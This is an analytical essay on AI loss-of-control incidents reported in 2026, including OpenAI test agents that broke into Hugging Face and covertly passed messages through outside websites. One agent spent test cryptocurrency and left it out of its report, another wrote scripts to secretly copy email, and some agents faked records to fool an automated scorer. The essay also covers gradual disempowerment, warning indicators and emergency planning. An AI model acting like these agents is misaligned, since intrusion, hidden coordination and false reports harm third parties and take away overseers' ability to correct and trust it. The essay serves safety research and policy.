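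Other OpenAI agents had been cooperating outside security tests. Világgazdaság's *A nagy OpenAI-botrány* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that between May and July they left each other messages on old wikis, personal websites and university link shorteners, although they were only allowed to read the web. One researcher counted 18 such sites, and another group counted 23. One of the agents' tasks was to collect cancer statistics for Iowa. This was closer to spam than to hacking, but it shows that agents could start using other people's websites for their own purposes even outside a hacking test.

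In September OpenAI warned dozens of organizations that its agents had behaved improperly on their websites. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, citing the BBC, names the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission among them. The agents were looking for public information, but some tried to get around the sites' protections. OpenAI also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission in October and left this out of its report.

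OpenAI disclosed the strangest case on November 18. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that was writing a document about health and fitness during a training run. Long-running agents sometimes replace the record of their work with a summary to save space. This agent's summary was accurate, but afterwards the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address, but never ran them. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agent called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning.

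OpenAI said the behavior "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". A prompt injection is a hidden instruction, for instance in an email, meant to make an AI system work for somebody other than its user. If OpenAI is right, training meant to protect the model from prompt injections may have taught it to produce them. The explanation for July doesn't fit this case, because no score or reward explains why an agent writing about fitness would copy email.

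It is harder to say how common such incidents are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days up to August 7, compared with a peak of 10.5 in March, Hindustan Times reports. But companies were running more agents by then, and people were probably more likely to report incidents after the news from Hugging Face.

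Agents also differed in what they were willing to do. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by AI models to get results by deceiving people, 17 of them by Mythos 5. But during the Hugging Face attack, one agent in a group that was breaking into a company's servers thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to data. It worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for permission. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical objections stopped the plan to email the researcher.

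### What the stories had said

After an event, readers can easily find it in an old story, because they know which sentences to look for. It helps to go back to the exact words and their dates. These are the closest earlier texts for the main features of the incidents:

| What happened in 2026 | Closest earlier text | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Agents chased a score against their designers' wishes | Ajeya Cotra, July 2022: AI systems end up "playing the training game" | Very |
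| Copies of a model worked together | *AI 2027*, April 2025: copies form a "corporation-within-a-corporation" | Partly; in the story, the company had put them to work together |
| Agents broke into outside systems | *AI 2027*: Agent-2 could "hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection" | Partly; the real agents wanted information, not somewhere to run |
| It began during a company's own test | Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025: Sable goes wrong while working on famous unsolved problems in mathematics | Partly |
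| Impossible tasks set it off | OpenAI on its model o1, September 2024: "when that goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources" | Very, but this was a real event |
| A model treated a real target as part of an exercise | The film *WarGames*, 1983: asked whether this is a game or real, the computer answers, "What's the difference?" | Loosely |
| The agents had no long-term plan | Christiano, 2019, part 1: AI helps us "get what we can measure" | Partly; nobody breaks into anything |

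The stories were most accurate about motive. Cotra's essay describes a model that learns to do whatever earns a high score, including deceiving the people who judge it. In her story this leads to a takeover, because controlling the scoring is the surest way to score well. Four years later she was one of the three investigators who read the agents' reasoning. She knew what to look for, but she also had a reason to find it, since it would support her own theory.

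Writers had often imagined an AI system escaping from a sealed environment, but usually because it wanted to be free. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dangerous system behaves well during testing so that people will let it out, whereas the agents in 2026 behaved worst during testing. Someone who had prepared for Bostrom's story would sensibly have distrusted good test results, but might not have thought of the test itself as the danger. The Sable story is closer to what happened, since the trouble starts inside the company during a long run on very hard problems.

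The closest match to the trigger, an impossible task, is a real incident rather than a story. In a 2024 security test, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model gained more access to the test system than the test's designers had intended and used it to get the flag. OpenAI published the incident and called the behavior benign. The incident was a precursor to the 2026 breaches, with one agent instead of 1,200, and anyone who took it seriously could have checked whether later tests also contained impossible tasks.

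None of these texts contains the whole sequence, in which isolated agents with broken tasks find one another and attack a third company to learn about a check that nobody was running. The partial matches in the table deserve little credit, because people have written so much about AI that a patient reader could find one for almost anything.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 can hack into AI servers in January 2027. The real break-in happened six months earlier, even though AI progress had been slower than in the story. But Agent-2 could also have survived on its own outside the company, which is much harder than a three-day intrusion. The incidents did not test what the stories say about the kind of harm. Hugging Face lost private data and, for a few days, control of some servers, but nobody lost lasting influence over anything.

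AI companies already ran such tests in sealed environments, a useful precaution that the stories may have encouraged. OpenAI's precautions did not account for agents in separate tests working together, although *AI 2027* had described cooperation between copies.

### Loss of control, or a byproduct

In November 2026 Stuart Russell, who had compared our future to that of gorillas, told a conference in India that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He said OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

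These statements are compatible, because Russell describes OpenAI's loss of control and OpenAI describes why the agents acted. Nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the attack between July 11 and 13, because nobody there knew about it. That was a temporary loss of control. Staff started shutting the agents down on July 20 and stopped all use of the research model on July 25. Russell's version simplifies some details. Agents from a different model carried out part of the takeover of OpenAI's systems, using material the earlier agents had left behind.

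The word "byproduct" doesn't make the incident less like the stories either, since the deaths in "Production Web" are also a byproduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The main disagreement is about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. It also reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to break into systems when they run with the instructions and controls that customers get. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered. But according to the same report, agents left each other notes during ordinary training in May, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication increased as training went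 on. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single message started the exchange that 1,200 agents joined.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether small accidents will come before a large one. In 2014 Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with bad goals cooperates while it is weak and, once it is strong enough, strikes "without warning or provocation". On this view, a dangerous AI system would be clever enough to wait, and training makes this worse because developers remove the systems they catch misbehaving, which leaves those that escape notice.

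Others expect many accidents first. To wait successfully, a system has to know that people are watching, judge what they would notice, and keep pretending in every copy of itself. It would be surprising if AI systems learned all this before they learned to misbehave at all. Christiano's factory story is an example of this view. Unlike people who describe a sudden takeover, people who tell such stories have to explain why everyone goes on using AI after so many accidents, and they usually point to money and competition.

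The break-in counts against the strongest form of Bostrom's claim. These agents were skilled enough to break into a well-defended company, knew they had no permission, and did it anyway while writing down their reasons in English. They became skilled at hacking before they developed any general habit of waiting. The agents did try to deceive the automated scorer. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They saw no attempt to mislead human readers, but say they could have missed a more careful fake.

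The incident is much weaker evidence about systems that have a reason to wait. An agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, so the agent had nothing to gain by behaving well for a year. A patient system would have left no trace in July. Suppose impatient agents are 90 percent likely to cause a visible accident in a given year, and a patient system is also running somewhere and does nothing. An accident is still 90 percent likely, so seeing one doesn't change the odds that the patient system exists.

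The breaches also show how easily people can miss a warning. If the agents had only left each other notes, OpenAI might have kept treating the notes as a technical fault. Agents that put the same effort into deceiving human investigators would have been much harder to discover. The techniques these agents developed to fake records for the scorer also changed records that people read.

A warning shot also has to change what people do. OpenAI rebuilt its test environment and began reading its agents' reasoning more systematically, and its automatic monitoring detected the email scripts in October. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can access. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Such a rule would mean more testing of the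 most capable models, which could itself be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

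## Gradual disempowerment, and the indicators that might reveal it

*Gradual disempowerment* is a loss of human influence in small steps, as institutions come to need people less. It can happen without anyone seizing power or breaking a rule. It might leave nothing to investigate, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, where the AI agents left logs and investigators published an account within six weeks. People would have to notice gradual disempowerment in statistics, and it isn't clear that anyone collects the right ones.

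### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments do roughly what people want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

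Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make things that people want. If AI systems did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the systems. Companies that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Employers would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers would make automation even more attractive.

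Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup. A government with automated security forces and income from AI companies would have less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and pay less attention to everyone else.

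Culture depends on people too, because an idea needs people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read texts could keep an idea in circulation even if it harmed everyone who believed it. In a set of notes titled *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic of the theory accepts this point and finds it worrying.

Solving a problem in one of these domains can create one in another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. Families can buy food again, but the state no longer depends on citizens for its funding. The state can threaten to stop the payments, and citizens have no taxes to withhold. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for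 decades.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, like horses whose work no longer covered their upkeep. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks. This would be harder to notice because economic growth and household income, the figures most governments watch, could look excellent throughout.

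### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh had proposed a related idea a year earlier in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her *accumulative hypothesis* says that AI may cause many smaller harms, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, which together weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, a shock that society would once have survived causes it to collapse. In a later version, which she calls the "perfect storm", manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights worsen one another.

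For example, suppose forged videos have taught people to distrust every official announcement, and then a cyberattack closes the banks for three days. The government says that deposits are safe, but nobody believes it, and the resulting panic does more damage than the attack. The trigger hardly matters, because with so little trust, other shocks could cause a similar panic. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which there may be no trigger and no collapse. The banks might work better than ever, but people would no longer have much say in what the banks did.

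We would test Kasirzadeh's theory by measuring how quickly a society recovers from shocks, and the theory of Kulveit and colleagues by measuring whose wishes decide what happens. Neither theory includes thresholds for danger. Kulveit and colleagues list them among their open questions, and Kasirzadeh leaves them to other work.

Judged by the four questions we asked about Shell's planners, both theories describe a kind of harm and a mechanism, but neither gives a date. In 2024, however, Andrew Critch, who wrote "Production Web", estimated a 40 percent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to extinction, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. As useful actions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but they admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan"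 for stopping the process.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think people would keep their incomes, and the influence that comes with them, if everybody held shares in AI companies or if governments taxed the companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge about English landowners, who were rich and well connected before the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

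The evidence from rentier states is mixed. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to provide free health care and many public jobs, so *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI, is wrong to say that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. But their citizens have little say in how the country is run, which makes these states a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a new source of income.

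Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually reacted to new technology. He expects organized resistance, and thinks people's expectations about AI may cause the largest upheavals before the technology itself could, just as a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will.

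Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who resist. Jedlička is right that they conclude this too quickly, since laws can bind all competitors at once. But strikes and tax revolts work only while employers need people's labor and governments need their taxes. If AI removes that dependence, people will have the most leverage early on, when the harm is least obvious.

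Matthew Barnett, who also criticized the chess comparison, raised a different objection in the discussion under Kulveit's forum post about the paper. He asked whether peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view, since aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. Millidge uses the same example to argue that humans could lose power. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who let most of them keep their property and civil rights. We can't assume that we would keep ours in an economy run by AI systems.

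In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very smart people follow the argument about jobs and then avoid what it implies for states and culture. Others tell him he is retelling one of Christiano's stories. His theory resembles Christiano's slow scenario, but it could come true even if every AI system did what its owner asked, without cheating or learning the wrong goals.

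### What a good indicator needs

A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before the outcome it warns of. To be useful, it should change early enough for people to alter course. It should also measure AI's influence and not just its use, because a company that checks its spelling with AI and one that lets AI choose its suppliers are both using it. It should be hard for people with an interest in the result to distort. Somebody should also decide in advance what level would lead to action. Otherwise people can explain away each new figure, as some horse breeders did with the falling number of foals.

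Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of popular content that AI creates. Few of these exist as regular statistics. The following figures do exist:

| Measurement | Latest figures | What it measures | How easy to distort |
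|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI | 15% in July 2025, 19% in June 2026 | Mostly hiring | Hard, because it comes from payroll records |
| American firms that use AI | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 | Use | Depends on what firms count as use |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Influence within one company | Easy, because the company rates itself |
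| Claude conversations with a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% in one week of December 2025 | Influence over individuals | Easy, for the same reason |

None of these indicators has an agreed threshold. The US Census Bureau's figure for firms is a reasonable guide to how fast AI is spreading. But it could reach 100 percent without people losing any influence, or stay at 22 percent while those firms handed all their important decisions to AI.

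Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring influence, because it concerns who directs the work. It rose very quickly, although people still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which outsiders can't easily check. The company also has reasons to want a high figure, which might impress investors, and reasons to want a low one, which might reassure regulators.

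### Fewer jobs for beginners

The employment gap is the best documented of these measurements. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

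The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI and in other occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*, young people's employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and risen by about 10 percent in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19 percent below 1. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and the headline of The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* is wrong.

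The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them, so the number may be an early signal, like the number of foals on American farms.

According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed the gap on high interest rates, and other critics blamed it on remote work, the aftereffects of the pandemic or overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline wasn't just a return to normal.

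Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it, their estimate of the effect falls by half, from about -0.18 to -0.09, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Graduates often work in exposed jobs, so part of the gap may reflect a bad job market for all graduates. But if AI is one reason for that bad market, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also reports that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

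Using a national survey, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop is not unemployed. The overall effect also seems small so far. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI removes about 25,000 American jobs a month and adds 9,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. The net monthly loss of 16,000 is about one job in 10,000.

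The gap also shows why it is hard to set a threshold in advance. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 percent, but they used a different method, so readers can't compare those figures with the 19 percent. If a government had promised in 2025 to act when the gap reached 18 percent, officials could now argue about whether the gap had reached that level.

Even a reliable measurement of the gap would cover only the beginning of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Fewer jobs for beginners would have to reduce workers' overall share of income, then make governments less dependent on workers' taxes, and then make governments listen less to workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that even the pay of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has hardly changed.

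### Conversations with Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in conversations between one person and an AI system. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with Claude's, or lead users to act against their own values. Two members of the team, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

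The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who thought that intelligence agencies were following them, or that they were prophets. Milder problems were more frequent, and about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk. Some users sent Claude's drafts word for word and regretted it, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

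The measurements are rough. The classifier came within one level of a human judge in over 95 percent of cases, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that gave every conversation a rating of "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did afterwards.

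In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, problems became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than the average conversation. A company that judged its AI by customer satisfaction could therefore make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved. The study is much weaker evidence about society as a whole. A million people could each get good advice from Claude while governments stopped listening to them, and their conversations would show nothing unusual.

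### Measuring influence over governments

For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how complex laws are, how much AI is involved in writing and applying them, and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The last is closest to what we want to know but also the hardest to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but only as shorthand, and concedes that any value depends on which kinds of influence we think matter and whose interests we count.

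In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried a more concrete approach, comparing the opinions of average and wealthy Americans on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government then did. After accounting for the wealthy and organized interest groups, they found that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich want the same thing on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. Researchers could in principle repeat this comparison every few years to see whether policy still follows what any group of people wants. But the original study needed two decades of decisions, which is too slow for an early warning. It also shows that many people may have little influence even without AI, so a change in measured influence would be more informative than a low level alone.

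Armed forces may be a better place to start, because they keep records of who gave which order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders could lose control so gradually that they notice only after they have given up their authority, and suggests following the same systems over time. One could count how often officers reject an AI system's recommendations. A decline would need careful interpretation, because officers may stop objecting if the advice improves or if they no longer have time to check it.

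### How much an alarm would prove

Suppose that researchers do find a good indicator and agree on a threshold. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that gradual disempowerment is under way, that the indicator raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases in which it is, and that it raises a false alarm in 20 percent of cases in which it isn't. Among 1,000 countries in this situation, 100 would be losing influence to AI, and 80 of those would get an alarm. Of the other 900, 180 would get a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

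80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 0.31

The alarm triples the probability, but false alarms still outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 20 / 740, or about 3 percent.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every real case. An indicator that never missed a case but kept its 20 percent rate of false alarms would raise the probability that an alarm is correct only to 36 percent. With 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, that probability would be 64 percent. But a stricter threshold usually reduces detection as well as false alarms. If it cut detection to 50 percent and false alarms to 5 percent, an alarm would be correct about half the time, but half of the countries in trouble would get no alarm.

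Two alarms from independent indicators would raise the probability from 10 to 64 percent. But a recession could reduce both entry-level hiring and tax revenue from wages, and then the second alarm would add very little evidence. Watching many indicators and reacting to any one of them is even less reliable. If ten independent indicators each have a 20 percent rate of false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 percent.

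These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because no country has yet lost its influence to AI. Still, a 31 percent chance of something irreversible is enough to justify cheap, reversible precautions, such as an outside audit or a pause in automating courts and tax offices. It is a weak basis for measures that would eliminate much of a country's economic growth.

### Signs of an approaching tipping point

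A warning may be possible even without knowing which threshold matters. A *tipping point* is a level beyond which a small further change causes a large shift that is hard to reverse. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach one, which scientists call *critical slowing down*. Similarly, if a bowl gradually becomes shallower, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back after each successive push, even though it still returns to the same place.

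In the simplest model, a system leaves its normal state after a shock, and part of that deviation remains a month later:

Next month's deviation = *k* × this month's deviation + a new random shock

If *k* is 0.5, half of the disturbance remains after a month. As *k* approaches 1, the system hardly recovers. The *variance*, which measures how widely the deviations spread, equals the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − *k*<sup>2</sup>). The *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely each month resembles the month before, is *k*.

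| *k* (autocorrelation) | Months until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance, if the shocks have a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25 |

The shocks are the same size in every row, so a researcher could see the danger grow without knowing its cause.

This has worked in experiments. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues slowly added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left a neighboring lake alone for comparison. They reported in 2011 that the warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues found the signs in yeast, which breaks down sugar outside its cells and dies out if too few cells contribute. In stock markets, however, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that prices became more variable before several large crashes but did not recover more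 slowly.

Gradual disempowerment may never produce the signs, because it may have no tipping point. Farm horses declined for four decades without one. A large shock could also push a society past a tipping point while the usual measurements still looked normal. And researchers need many observations to see the signs in time. Carpenter's team could measure its lake often, but many social statistics come out once a year. With 30 yearly figures, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, which is too wide to tell a fairly safe society from one in trouble.

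The method fits Kasirzadeh's theory better than Kulveit and colleagues', because she expects society to recover less and less well from shocks. Governments could record how long payment systems, hospitals and public trust take to return to normal after a disruption, and check whether recovery is slowing. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues fear, recovery times might instead get shorter. They describe a state that uses AI to predict and prevent protests. Its politics would vary less from month to month and recover faster from each disturbance, so a researcher looking for critical slowing down would conclude that the country was becoming more stable.

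## Preparing for failures that no scenario names

A government can prepare for disempowerment even if it has no reliable alarm for it and no idea which scenario to believe. Bert Dunn's rule about the cooling pumps would have worked whichever valve had stuck. Since 2025 several researchers have tried to write plans for loss of control that likewise don't rely on one chain of causes. The plans still make some assumptions about how things would go wrong, but some of the proposals make very few.

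### Plans that start from the outcome

For the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 described the outcome clearly enough for them to estimate what it would cost. They grouped the 12 by outcome, such as a pandemic, a war or extinction, because most scenarios combined several mechanisms that were largely impossible to separate. Although this overlap is evidence about the scenarios and not about AI, it leaves little hope of finding the most likely mechanism by comparing them.

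The playbook distinguishes three degrees of severity. A *deviation* is easy to stop and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American assessment of national risks. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually end it. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

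Money is a poor measure for this purpose. Stix and colleagues wanted to rate both how severe a scenario was and how hard it would be to stop, but they used the same cost estimate for both. They left out human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain, and a cost estimate would have measured it poorly anyway, since people could lose their influence while the economy boomed. The measure also makes precursors look unimportant. Unless the Hugging Face break-in cost more than a billion dollars, it counts only as a deviation. Stix and colleagues recognize that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but they concentrate on the two higher degrees.

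The advice from Stix and colleagues depends much less on how control would be lost. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape control, so the playbook concentrates on where people use a system, what it can access and what it may do without approval. It recommends giving a system only the access its task requires, which helps whether the system has hostile goals or malfunctions. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to continue even if somebody solves the alignment problem, so they think a society that relies on AI for critical work will need emergency plans indefinitely.

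Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first asks whether people could regain control. If they could, though with heavy losses, they need a response plan; if not, only what they did beforehand matters. He then divides the recoverable cases into accidents and deliberate action by an AI system. Automatic cut-outs, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse, suit accidents because people can reset them quickly. Measures against an AI system acting deliberately have to stay in place until someone confirms that the danger is over.

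This part of the plan does depend on the mechanism, because responders have to know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher admits that he doesn't explain how they would tell. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators needed access to the agents' written reasoning to work out their motives, and even then disagreed with OpenAI about what those motives were. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as an accident, but a cut-out stops things that happen too fast, and a loss of influence over twenty years may never trigger one.

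Researchers at RAND took another approach to the worst outcome, which their leader, Michael Vermeer, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that detonating the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But several engineered diseases together might kill nearly everyone, if an AI system could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap much more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for people.

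Vermeer's team found that an AI system would have to do four things to succeed by any of these methods: aim at extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, hide its actions while getting people to help it, and keep working after society collapsed. Preventing any one of the four would stop all three methods, so a defender doesn't need to know which method to expect.

The four requirements still depend on the threats the team chose to study. They don't fit Andrew Critch's "Production Web", in which people die although no system aims to kill them. The team also asked only about extinction. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations couldn't kill them all and keep running, but it could still make their decisions for them.

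Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that humans would probably not regain control once they had lost it. An AI system that had taken control could then spend as long as it needed acquiring whatever it lacked. If this is right, people who survived a failed attempt at extinction would be safe only if they had regained control.

### Emergencies that nobody has defined

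In a second RAND project, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They also found that AI companies had set no clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. They recommend a shared definition, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and possibly a legal duty to report incidents.

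Most of these proposals hardly depend on knowing how a failure would happen, because an employee can report strange behavior without being able to explain it. OpenAI's staff learned only a week after the Hugging Face attack that their own agents had carried it out. If both companies had reported to the same office, somebody there might have made the connection sooner.

Some governments have started to plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends adapting existing arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, could use its crisis procedures for a financial shock caused by AI, because regulators would have to calm the same panic whether a forged video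 or a faulty trading program started it.

All these preparations assume that somebody will declare an emergency, but gradual disempowerment might never give anyone a reason to declare one on any particular day.

### Starting from the loss

Engineers who analyze hazards have a method that doesn't begin with a list of faulty parts. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, for industries in which accidents can kill people. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted it to systems that contain AI. It has four steps:

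1. Name the losses to prevent, and the conditions (called hazards) that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to them.
3. For every command, work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would be unsafe.
4. Look for reasons why that could happen.

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to thousands of families. An AI system checks their records every month and suspends payments to families that no longer seem to qualify. Caseworkers review the suspensions and can reverse them, and their manager sees how many they reverse each week.

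The loss to prevent is a family losing its home when it was entitled to the money. The hazard is such a family going more than two weeks without a payment. In the drawing, the manager directs the caseworkers, who can overrule the AI system that controls the payments. The feedback consists of the system's reasons for each suspension and the weekly number of reversals.

One of the commands is "reverse this suspension". STPA gives four ways in which it could be unsafe:

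| Problem with the command | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A caseworker trusts the system and lets a wrong suspension stand |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | The city goes on paying a family that has moved away |
| It comes at the wrong time | The landlord has already evicted the family |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The system suspends the same family again at the next monthly check |

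As an example of the third row, suppose the caseworkers can review 100 suspensions a week, and the system usually makes 100, of which 10 are wrong. Then the city changes its income limits, and the system starts making 400 a week, with 10 percent still wrong. The queue grows by 300 cases a week. After four weeks, 1,200 families are waiting, and the next family to join will wait about twelve weeks.

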